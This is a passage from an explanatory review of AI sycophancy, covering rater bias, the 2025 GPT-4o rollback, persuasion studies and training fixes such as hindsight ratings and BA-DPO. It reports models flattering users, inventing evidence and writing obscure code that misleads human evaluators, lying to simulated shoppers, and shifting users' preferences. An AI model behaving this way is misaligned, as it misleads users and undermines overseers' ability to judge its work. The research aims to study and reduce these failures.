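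Language-model judges can add to the problem when their instructions equate kindness with agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write scoring guides for 20 appealing values, such as supportiveness and empathy. The guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained with these guides agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for guides that favoured the opposite values. But the researchers had selected values that seemed likely to cause trouble, and 20 values chosen at random had effects in both directions.

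### Profiles and warmth

Personal information about a user can make a trained model more sycophantic. Many assistants store facts about a user and add them before each new message. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages designed to get an assistant to agree with a doubtful claim, each written as if by an invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person.

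The matching profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, from about 22% to 29%. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to the match between the person and the claim. The increase is probably smaller in everyday use, because real profiles are usually vaguer than these invented ones and the test messages were unusually likely to elicit agreement.

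Users may well like an assistant that remembers them. If a user's profile lists them as a nurse, the model can use medical terms without explaining them. But the profile should not make the model more willing to accept a mistaken claim the nurse makes about tax law. Developers can test for this by sending the same claim with and without the profile.

Training a model to sound warm carries a similar risk. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher fine-tuned five language models to write more warmly and tested them on factual and medical questions. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, they concluded that such training can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy. In a 2025 preprint, they reported that the warm models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the original models'. The warm models were especially likely to endorse a false belief when the user expressed sadness.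 Training the same models to sound cold did not have this effect, so the warmth seems to be responsible rather than fine-tuning in general.

An assistant can be both warm and accurate, so a developer who wants a warm one doesn't have to accept these errors. But rewarding warmth alone is risky, because warm people in training text may also be more reluctant to contradict each other. The developer should reward warmth and accuracy together, and include sad users with mistaken beliefs in the tests.

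### What agreement does to people

Raters' enjoyment of agreement matters partly because agreement can harm them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how it affects the way people handle quarrels. They first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had. The models affirmed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases. When asked for general advice, they endorsed users' actions 48% more often than people did.

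The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dilemma from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants talked with an AI for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives. One version of the AI took their side and the other didn't.

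After the approving replies, participants felt more in the right, by 62% and 43% in the imagined dilemmas and 25% in the real conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

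People still preferred the AI that took their side. They rated its replies 9–15% higher in quality, trusted it 6–9% more, and were about 13% more likely to want to use it again. Training a model on these ratings would teach it to side with users.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show how much of the difference came from approval and how much from disapproval. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments also measured intentions straight after one exchange, and some people who meant to apologise may never have done so.

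The real conflicts are also harder to interpret because nobody had established who was at fault. Some participants may have been treated badly and had nothing to apologise for. If so, the approving AI was right, and the other may have talked them into a needless apology. The imagined dilemmas are better evidence of harm from sycophancy because a community had already judged the behaviour, though its members had heard only one side.

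Participants often described the approving AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many took its approval as an independent judgement. Telling them that the reply came from an AI did not protect them. Telling them that the assistant approves of nearly everyone would better test whether they would still prefer it if they knew how it worked. If they then stopped wanting its opinion, their preference would have rested on a mistake about what the approval meant.

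The part of a chatbot's reply that people enjoy may also be separable from the part that misleads them. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues, such as gun control, with chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them. In the third, with 1,183 participants, some chatbots supplied facts and others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the change in people's attitudes, while validation drove their enjoyment. In such a discussion, an assistant could acknowledge why the user cares about the issue and still give the facts on both sides.

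This is harder in a quarrel, where the approval itself may mislead. An assistant can acknowledge a feeling ("I can see why you were angry") without endorsing what the person did ("You were right to walk out"). Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly, human-like tone did not significantly change how right participants felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. An assistant can therefore keep the friendly tone and change its verdict on what the person did. It can also ask how the other person saw things, a perspective less often considered in the study's sycophantic replies.

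Users notice some flattery. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* summarises a study by Yuan Sun and Ting Wang in which people grew sceptical when a chatbot both shifted to their view and complimented them. User ratings may therefore discourage gushing praise but still reward an assistant that quietly shifts to the user's opinion, which is harder to notice and can mislead users just as much.

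### GPT-4o

The best-known case of a developer overriding its users' taste for agreement involves GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model in early 2025. On 25 April that year, OpenAI released an update that made it markedly more sycophantic. Users posted examples of it praising absurd business ideas, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI wrote afterwards that the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

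In its second account of what went wrong, OpenAI attributed the increased sycophancy partly to the new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believed that this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. It also said that users' stored memories sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

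Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automatic tests, which looked good, and tried the new version with a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The complaints show that users' ratings of individual replies can conflict with their opinion of the product as a whole. Someone may give a thumbs-up to each of ten flattering replies and then be annoyed that the model calls everything they write brilliant. For those users, withdrawing the update matched their opinion of the product and overrode their ratings.

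When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o itself with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a model they relied on for creative work or whose warmth they valued. OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. In January 2026 the company announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them protested again.

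The protests can be read as evidence of dependence. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with an approving AI made people more inclined to return, and some users had been talking to GPT-4o for over a year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in an August 2025 interview that some people had asked for the old ChatGPT back because nobody in their lives had ever supported them. On this reading, the strength of the protests is a reason for concern, and giving users what they asked for would deepen their dependence.

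The other reading is that the protests deserve respect. The protesters were adults with a considered preference, and they had far more experience of the model than a contractor who compares two answers in a minute. Some had lived with a warm assistant for a year. Dismissing their request as a symptom treats them as incompetent to judge what is good for them, an insult that critics of paternalism object to. Someone with few friends may also have good reason to value a supportive voice.

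The protests alone don't show which reading is right, since dependent users and contented ones would both complain. Even long-time users, who knew how the conversations felt, may not have known how often the model had endorsed a mistake. OpenAI could have learned more by offering protesters a model that was equally warm but corrected them when they were wrong. Those who were content with it would have wanted warmth, a preference OpenAI had no need to override. If others rejected it because it disagreed with them, the case for overriding their preference would be stronger.

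Even if the protesters were right about what was good for them, that didn't oblige OpenAI to keep the model available forever. A company may retire a product because it is expensive to run, and that is not paternalism. But people who rely on a model have a reasonable claim to some warning. OpenAI gave them almost none in August 2025 and about two weeks in 2026.

### A grieving user

A user writes, "My dad died on Sunday. I keep thinking I should have made him see a doctor. Please just tell me it wasn't my fault."

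The user wants comfort, and a model can give much of it without taking a position on any claim, for example by saying how sorry it is or asking what their father was like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues count supportive language as sycophancy only if it endorses something doubtful or fails to challenge something that needs challenging.

However, the model can't verify "It wasn't your fault", because it has no information about what symptoms the father had or what he told his family. It can still point out that the user is judging last week's decision by what they learned on Sunday, and that their father was an adult who made his own choices about doctors. If he hid his symptoms, the model can say plainly that the user couldn't have acted on something they didn't know. But "Nothing could have saved him" would be an unsupported medical claim, even if raters liked it best.

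Agreement can also be unkind. If a user writes "I killed him", a model that simply matches the user's stated belief will confirm it. That agreement would be inappropriate, although it would not be flattery.

Suppose the user mentions that their father had chest pains for a week before he died. Earlier treatment might well have saved him, but the model need not volunteer this. The user hasn't asked, the information can't help their father, and leaving it out doesn't mislead them as long as the model doesn't imply the opposite. But if they return a month later and ask, "Would he have lived if I'd called an ambulance on Monday?", the model could check that they want a medical answer and, if they do, say that early treatment often helps but that nobody can be sure it would have saved him.

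If the user adds that their brother now has the same pains, the model should immediately tell them to call an ambulance for him. His life matters more than the user's wish to hear only comforting things, and most grieving people would surely want to be told.

### A writer who asks only for encouragement

Another user pastes in the first chapter of a novel and writes, "Please only encourage me. No criticism." The dialogue is lively, but the first ten pages describe the weather.

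The model can follow a writer's request to leave out criticism. Writers often know that a draft has problems and want to finish it before they hear about them, and a list of faults might stop them from writing. The model can praise the dialogue, quote a line that works and say it would like to see what the two sisters do next. All of this can be true. The reply leaves out the problem with the weather, but the writer asked for that, so they know it isn't a full assessment.

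The request doesn't permit false praise. If the model falsely calls the opening gripping, the writer may believe it. Inflated praise also makes sincere praise less informative. Suppose 10 chapters in 100 are ready to send to a literary agent, and a model responds "This is ready" to all ten and to half of the other 90. Only 10 of the 55 chapters it praises, about 18%, are ready.

Sharma and colleagues tested for inflated praise by asking assistants to comment on poems, arguments and mathematical solutions, sometimes adding "I wrote this" or "I really like this". The 2023 models gave the same text more positive feedback when the user claimed to have written it or to like it. A developer could run this test on the novel. The model could reasonably be gentler with the author than with a stranger, but it shouldn't tell one that the opening is gripping and the other that it is slow.

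The writer may then ask, "So shall I send it to agents tomorrow?" The writer is now asking for an assessment, which the earlier ban on criticism doesn't clearly cover. Many agents will consider a book only once, so the writer could lose a chance with them if the model wrongly says yes. The model could say, "I'd wait. The dialogue is strong, but the opening has a problem that could put agents off. Do you want to hear about it now?" This tells the writer what they need to know for the decision and lets them choose when to hear the details.

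If the writer replies that they know the piece needs work and want to send it anyway, the risk is theirs to take. The model should help with the covering letter and can praise the dialogue there as warmly as it deserves.

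## Approval won by persuasion, and later regret

A homeowner with no view either way asks an assistant whether to replace a twelve-year-old boiler that still works. The assistant gives nine reasons to replace it, and by the end the homeowner wants a new one and clicks the thumbs-up. That click is little evidence that the advice was good, because nearly everything the homeowner knows about the question comes from the answer they are rating.

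How much an approval is worth depends on how much more readily people approve right answers than wrong ones:

odds that an approved answer is right = odds before × (approval rate for right answers / approval rate for wrong answers)

If people approve 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, an approval makes the odds that an answer is right four times as high. If a model can make wrong answers as convincing as right ones, people will approve both at the same rate, and an approval won't change those odds.

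### Counting arguments instead of weighing them

In the 1980s, psychologists studied when people check an argument. Shelly Chaiken distinguished examining a message carefully from relying on simple rules, such as trusting experts. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo argued that people examine arguments closely only when they are able and motivated to. In experiments published in 1984, they varied how many arguments students read for a proposal and how good the arguments were. When the proposal would hardly affect the students, more arguments won more agreement even if the arguments were weak. When it would affect them directly, extra arguments helped only if they were strong.

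The homeowner is motivated but can't check a claim about a boiler's efficiency. A contract rater judging the same answer has no stake in the boiler and perhaps two minutes to spend. Both may judge the answer by how many reasons it gives. This works fairly well with people, because someone with a poor case tends to run out of things to say. It is less reliable with a language model, which can in seconds list nine reasons for replacing the boiler and nine for keeping it.

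### Wrong answers that became more convincing

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes approval a worse guide to correctness. Their models were small and are now old, so the exact rates they found are out of date.

In the reading task, a model answered a two-option question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which option was right and could consult the passage. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct verdicts, so their approval reflected what they judged to be correct and had little to do with their tastes.

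The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, using a different reward model for each. One reward model had learned from people who judged similar arguments without a time limit, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Evaluators in a pilot had mostly relied on a few simple tests, so the researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark.

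| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, untimed judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct answers hardly changed. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than a coin toss.

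Suppose half of all programs are correct and evaluators approve 70% of the correct ones. An approved program is then correct 70% of the time before training and 59% of the time after. Even if evaluators approved every correct program after training, the figure would be only 68%.

The trained reading model invented or selected evidence that sounded authoritative. It also kept its argument consistent, whereas the earlier model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, which left evaluators to rely on their tests. In one example, its program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, and its code was clearer, so evaluators could easily find the error.

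Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness doesn't explain the results. The reward model built on untimed judgements produced the largest rise in errors, so giving more time to the people whose judgements train the reward model doesn't seem to be enough. Rewarding correctness itself worked better, and models trained that way misled evaluators far less often when the models were wrong. A developer who rewards correctness overrides the evaluators' ratings but gives them the right answers they were looking for.

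### Persuasion by number of claims

In a conversation, a model can answer objections as well as make its case. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults for *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to one of the models.

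The researchers compared eight ways of prompting the models. The most effective, an instruction to supply facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. Reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values was less effective than the bare instruction, and tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point. Across the prompts, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

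Hackenburg and colleagues also built a reward model that predicted how far each reply would shift the listener. The persuading model generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This added 2.3 points to the open-source models' average effect of 7.3, and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The prompt for facts and evidence reduced accuracy more. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other prompts and 62% under this one.

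The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of accurate ones. Developers don't normally train assistants to change political opinions, but the experiment suggests how training a model to win approval could make it less accurate even if nobody rewarded it for lying.

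Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

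Listeners could not tell a persuader's true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Listeners also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. If they rated answers by that feeling, their ratings would reward both equally.

Listeners may have been counting arguments, but each claim may instead have added a little weight of its own, or a longer list may have been more likely to include the one point that mattered to a particular listener. Hackenburg and colleagues could not separate these explanations. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade sooner, and the models' effect did fade, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months. But the human persuaders' effect shrank by at least as large a share, from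 7.3 points to 0.4.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports less bleak results. Language models persuaded people in 83% of trials, compared with 65% for human persuaders. Human persuaders did significantly better when their claim was true. The difference for models was in the same direction but fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Participants' accuracy rose from 50% before the conversations to 69% in introductory trials and 61% in final ones, so on balance persuasion brought them closer to the truth.

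Defenders of deference can point out that Mill allowed persuading people with facts, which leaves the homeowner free to keep the old boiler. That is a good reply to anyone who objects to persuasion itself. But the homeowner's approval is useful for training only if false claims would have been less likely to win it.

### The hint people liked best

People may still prefer less useful advice even when they learn the right answer afterwards. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) asked 98 people to judge whether 40 claims were true. After a first guess, participants could ask for a hint, change their answer, and then find out whether they were right. The hints came in eight styles, including a plain statement of the key evidence, a step-by-step explanation and a series of questions.

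Participants preferred hints in a style called Alternative Framing, which surrounds the relevant fact with plausible but tangential detail, to every other style. For the claim that nitrogen was discovered in 1772, the hint explained that Daniel Rutherford had called the gas "noxious air" that year and that it didn't support combustion. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points with these hints, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). Plain evidence improved accuracy reliably but ranked in the middle. Hints with deliberate absurdities, such as noble gases being "generous", also improved accuracy reliably but did not rank highly. Confidence rose after all eight styles, including those that didn't reliably improve accuracy.

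Participants said they liked hints that were quick and easy to follow. A developer could try to meet that preference by presenting plain evidence in a pleasant style. The experiment is weaker evidence about which style works best, because each style was tested on a different set of five claims. The claims for Alternative Framing may have been harder, and its ten-point gain may be real.

### Flagged conversations that users rated well

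In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They used language models to flag conversations with the potential for three kinds of distortion:

- **Reality distortion:** the assistant could leave the user with false beliefs, for example by confirming that neighbours are spying on them.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user hands moral judgements to the assistant, such as whether their partner is a bad person.
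- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions that depend on their values, for example by sending a partner messages that the assistant wrote word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software.

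The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Flagged conversations of all three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held across subjects, so it wasn't just that people rate conversations about relationships more generously. But the researchers couldn't see how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

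Some conversations contained signs that the distortion had actually happened. Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings, but users who had acted, or judged someone, against their own values gave ratings well below average. Some of the latter had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to write "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

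Those low ratings are partly a product of the method. The classifier used regret as one of its main signs, so it tended to pick out unhappy users. It would miss anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude. The high ratings for false beliefs are more worrying, because most of the users who had acted on such beliefs still held them and so had no reason yet to feel regret.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether a reward model would amplify or correct these ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, such as a direct verdict on a moral question that the user should settle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers selected the highest-scoring reply from batches of different sizes. The share of selected replies that were disempowering changed little as the batches grew, so the reward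 model neither favoured such replies, as users apparently did, nor discouraged them.

The researchers also suggest that the ratings may reflect "a robust human desire to defer". Someone who asks what to text an ex may be tired of deciding and want someone else to do it. The researchers don't regard deference as harmful in itself, since children defer to parents and adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. If this explanation is right, the thumbs-up accurately reflects what the user wanted, and an assistant that answers "What do you think you should say?" gives them work they were trying to avoid.

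This explanation could be tested like other claims about informed preferences, by checking whether users still want to defer after learning how the messages turned out and that the assistant had heard only one side. Users who have sent drafted messages for a year, know how they were received and still want more probably do have a lasting wish to defer. The user who wrote "it wasn't me" had wanted a message that sounded like them. People who return to an assistant that takes their side, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, may believe they are deferring to an impartial judge.

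### Rating advice after the outcome

If people rate advice too early, a developer could ask them to rate it later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, proposed showing raters the consequences of an answer before they rate it. Real consequences can take months to appear, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical, so a language model simulates the consequences.

The main experiment used an online shop. It worked as follows:

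1. A simulated shopper asks the assistant about three products. The assistant can see all their features, but the shopper can't.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or leaves without buying.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. For example, the shopper may discover that the television they bought lacks the 8K resolution they wanted.
4. An evaluator, also a language model, compares two such episodes and chooses the better one. Training then proceeds as usual.

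With ordinary ratings, the evaluator chooses without seeing step 3.

The researchers also scored how well each shopper had really done. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $2,000 when the cheapest cost $1,500 scored 0.75.

Suppose none of the three televisions has 8K. An honest assistant says so and leaves the shopper a little disappointed, with a score of 0, while one that falsely says two of them do leaves the shopper happy, with a score of −1. In one of the paper's examples, a Llama model trained on immediate ratings told this lie, and the version trained with hindsight truthfully said that none had 8K.

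During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the shoppers' real scores fell below zero. With hindsight ratings, both rose and the real scores ended up positive. Experiments with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses had similar results. Liang and colleagues also report that hindsight training improved both outcomes and satisfaction in an online study with human participants.

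The method can work even with an imperfect simulator, because the simulator doesn't rely on what the assistant told the shopper. If the simulator wrongly treats a television as having 8K, the assistant may learn that mistake, but exaggerating won't improve its rating.

But ratings made in hindsight depend partly on luck. Suppose a traveller asks whether to buy a £40 insurance policy against a £5,000 loss that has a 2% chance of happening. The expected loss is £100, so the policy is worth buying. But 98 travellers in 100 will never need it, so raters who see only one traveller's outcome will prefer the advice not to buy 98% of the time. The rater who had the current bus timetable favoured overconfident answers for much the same reason. Training on average gains and losses would avoid the problem, as would showing each rater the full range of outcomes.

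### Preferences the model has changed

Hindsight ratings also assume that the person wants the same things before and after. This is reasonable in the shop, since the shopper wants 8K throughout. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) considers what happens when the assistant can change what a person wants.

In one of their examples, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. In a darker version, the assistant was trained to maximise her future satisfaction and learned that soothing her worries worked better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content, which would have horrified her earlier self.

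In another example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see any, so he rates the first one −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one +100. If the developer adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is 100 after three theories and 800 after ten, so an assistant trained to maximize this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

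The developer could instead judge everything by Bob's original preferences, and the assistant would not try to change them. But if Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer recorded his preferences, the assistant would show him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues similarly warn that if a therapy chatbot learned what its user, Charlie, wanted at the start, it might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question.

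"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" calls a situation normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every preference the person might come to have. The paper compares eight rules for choosing which preferences to serve. Each rule either led to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the assistant could often do nothing. The paper still expresses cautious optimism, because people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved the problem.

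A defender of informed preferences could say that the better-informed version of Bob should decide. That works if the conspiracy theories are false and only one version of Bob believes them. It helps less with Alice, who may know exactly what fast food does to her both when she forbids it and when she orders it.

### Whether regret marks the mistake

One reply is to judge the assistant by whether the person later regrets what happened. On this view, the assistant was wrong to go along with the earlier preference, or to change it, if the person regrets the result, and did no harm if they are content. This test works for the shopper without 8K and for many of the people who sent messages that didn't sound like them.

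A test based on later regret fails for Bob, who is happy as a conspiracy theorist. If lack of regret were enough, an assistant could justify almost any influence by making it thorough enough to prevent regret. But some changes that people would have refused in advance are welcome, and Carroll and colleagues note that the same scores can fit a different story in which the influence looks desirable. Suppose Bob is afraid of water and never wants to hear about swimming. An assistant talks him into a first lesson, which he hates, but afterward he loves swimming. The scores could be the same as in the conspiracy example, and Bob is equally glad later.

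The two stories differ in how the assistant changed Bob's mind. His later approval deserves some weight if the assistant told him only true things about swimming, he could see that it was encouraging him, and he could have stopped at any time. A developer can check these conditions from the conversation without asking whether Bob is glad. Choosing them is still a moral judgement, and people can disagree about how hard the assistant may push a frightened man.

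Regret can also be misplaced. Suppose the homeowner buys a new boiler on good advice, and a month later the government announces a subsidy for new boilers. They will probably wish they had waited, but nobody could have foreseen the subsidy. Marking the answer down because of that regret would teach the model to avoid good advice that happened to turn out badly.

A harder case is Derek, whom Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then dislike the life. If he complained, his unhappiness alone wouldn't show that the assistant had made a mistake, because he had already accepted that risk. But he may have had no idea how lonely the work would be. If so, his regret is partly about something he didn't know when he chose, which is a better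 reason for the assistant to warn the next would-be poet about the loneliness than to talk them out of poetry.

Developers would therefore learn more by asking people why they regret something than by counting how many do. If the homeowner complains that the efficiency figure was false, the developer should train against the answer, however many people liked it at the time. The developer doesn't need to do so if the complaint is about the subsidy.

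When no fact is in dispute, as with Alice, it helps to ask what changed her mind. If her doctor has since given her the all-clear, her old instruction has lost its purpose and the assistant can order the burger. If the assistant has spent months telling her not to worry, it should correct anything misleading it said before treating her request as a change of heart. If she is just tired and hungry on a Friday night, that is probably the situation she had in mind when she asked it to refuse, so it should at least remind her of that instruction.

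## Ways of overriding a preference, and who may choose them

A runner with a sore knee asks an assistant whether they can still run a marathon in three weeks. Raters prefer "Listen to your body and you'll be fine!" to an answer that recommends resting for two weeks and probably missing the race. If the developer has good evidence that the second answer is better, it can train or instruct the model to give that answer in several ways, some of which leave much more of the decision to the runner than others.

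### From the choice of raters to a setting

The developer could hire physiotherapists as raters, or keep the same raters and ask which answer is safer for the knee. Kraus and Kroll (2025) argue in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* that how to handle disagreement depends on the question. If raters disagree about how often a name occurs in a document, at least one of them has miscounted, and the developer should resolve the disagreement. If they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they are drawing on their own beliefs and experience, so the developer should keep the disagreement and check that the raters represent the people who will use the model. By that standard, physiotherapists are the right people to ask whether the knee needs rest, but they have no special claim to decide whether the race is worth the pain.

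Detailed instructions can also keep raters' own views out of the data. Kraus and Kroll recount how UCLA researchers had people classify television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers aimed for consistent labels and got them, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. A ten-page definition of a helpful answer could have a similar effect.

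A statistical correction changes what the model learns from the ratings without changing the ratings themselves. The runner can't see the correction or who the raters were.

Written rules are easier to inspect. In *SIGMA*, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues (2026) adapted Claude's constitution and other material into a specification and had a Qwen model train itself on it. The model wrote 7,137 pairs of dilemmas, with a checklist for grading the answers to each, and then graded its own answers. On a test in which users object to the model's answers, the share of questions it ended up answering correctly rose slightly, from 84.2% to 86.3%. The same training cut unethical actions in simulated office scenarios from 79.1% to 3.8%. When the researchers rewarded the model for following the specification but left out the checklists, it became slightly more willing to carry out harmful requests than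 before training. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from details in the checklists that nobody would find by reading the specification.

The model can also give frank advice in the tone that raters liked: "Three weeks is tight, and I know how much work you've put in. I'd rest that knee for two of them, even if you miss the race." The runner can see this override and ignore it. A setting that lets the runner choose between encouragement and blunt advice gives them more control.

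| Means of override | What the runner can see | What the runner can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters or questions | Only the resulting answer | Ask for another kind of answer |
| Statistical correction | Only the resulting answer | Ask for another kind of answer |
| Written rule | The rule, if the developer publishes it | Change it, if it is only a default |
| Frank reply in a warm tone | The advice and the reasons | Ignore the advice |
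| Setting | The options | Choose one |

A runner who thinks encouraging answers are as accurate as other answers may choose the "encouraging" setting because of the same mistake that misled the raters. A label such as "Encouraging: leaves out problems unless they are serious" would help. Many people will never open the settings, so the developer still decides what kind of answers they get.

### Estimating a shared bias

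Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, describe a statistical correction that a developer can apply to any feature a program can detect. The name stands for bias-adjusted direct preference optimisation. Ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), the shortcut that needs no separate reward model, assumes that raters have no bias. Ferrara and colleagues assume that an answer has the same underlying quality for everyone, but that each rater adds a fixed bonus, positive or negative, to answers with the feature:

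P(rater chooses A over B) = sigmoid(β × m + θ × d)

Here m is how far training has moved the model's log-odds of writing A instead of B. Multiplied by β, it plays the part of the reward gap. The rater's bias is θ (theta). The value of d is 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 if both or neither do. The method works as follows:

1. The developer names a feature. For length, Ferrara and colleagues call an answer long if it has at least 1.5 times as many words as the other one.
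2. Training begins from the starting model, with every bias set to zero.
3. For each comparison, the formula predicts the rater's choice. The program then adjusts the model and the biases together to make the actual choice more probable.
4. The developer discards the biases and keeps the model.

The third step makes some choices count for more than others. Suppose the estimated bias towards long answers is 0.8 and the model hasn't changed yet. A choice between two short answers has a weight of 0.5, as in ordinary DPO. When a rater picks a long answer over a short one, the weight falls to 0.31, because the bias already explains part of the choice. When a rater picks the short one, the weight rises to 0.69. If raters pick the long answer 69 times in 100, the pushes on the model towards and away from length cancel out (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69), and the model can still learn from whatever else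 distinguishes the answers.

The votes show how much raters' biases differ, but not how large each bias is. Suppose Ana picks the longer answer in 80% of a set of similar pairs and Ben picks it in 60%. Their log-odds are 1.39 and 0.41, so Ana's bias exceeds Ben's by 0.98. These votes fit three explanations equally well. The longer answers may be no better, in which case both raters are biased toward length. They may be better by 0.41, in which case Ben is unbiased and only Ana is biased. Or they may be better by 1.39, in which case Ana is unbiased and Ben is biased against length.

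Ferrara and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the developer has to supply the missing number. By default, their method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model and treats the raters' shared tendency as bias. The developer can instead set a target, such as signing half of all letters with a woman's name. Counting even a little of the shared tendency as quality can make long answers much more common, because training amplifies small preferences.

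### Results with planted and real biases

To test the method on biases of known size, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to existing answers, using first names that suggested a gender and a race. Sixty simulated raters then compared the answers. Their biases averaged about 1.0 towards women's names and about 1.0 towards names common among Black Americans, though a third of the raters had the opposite racial bias.

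The real biases come from MultiPref, a public dataset of 30,847 judgements by 227 people. When only one answer was long, these raters picked it about 73% of the time. The table shows results for the version of the method that estimates a single bias for all raters. Estimating a separate bias for each rater gave similar results.

| | Starting model | After DPO | After BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women's names, small model | 49.8% | 96.4% | 54.9% |
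| Women's names, larger model | 46.5% | 96.7% | 49.2% |
| Black-coded names, small model | 51.7% | 99.1% | 60.8% |
| Black-coded names, larger model | 52.1% | 98.6% | 55.5% |
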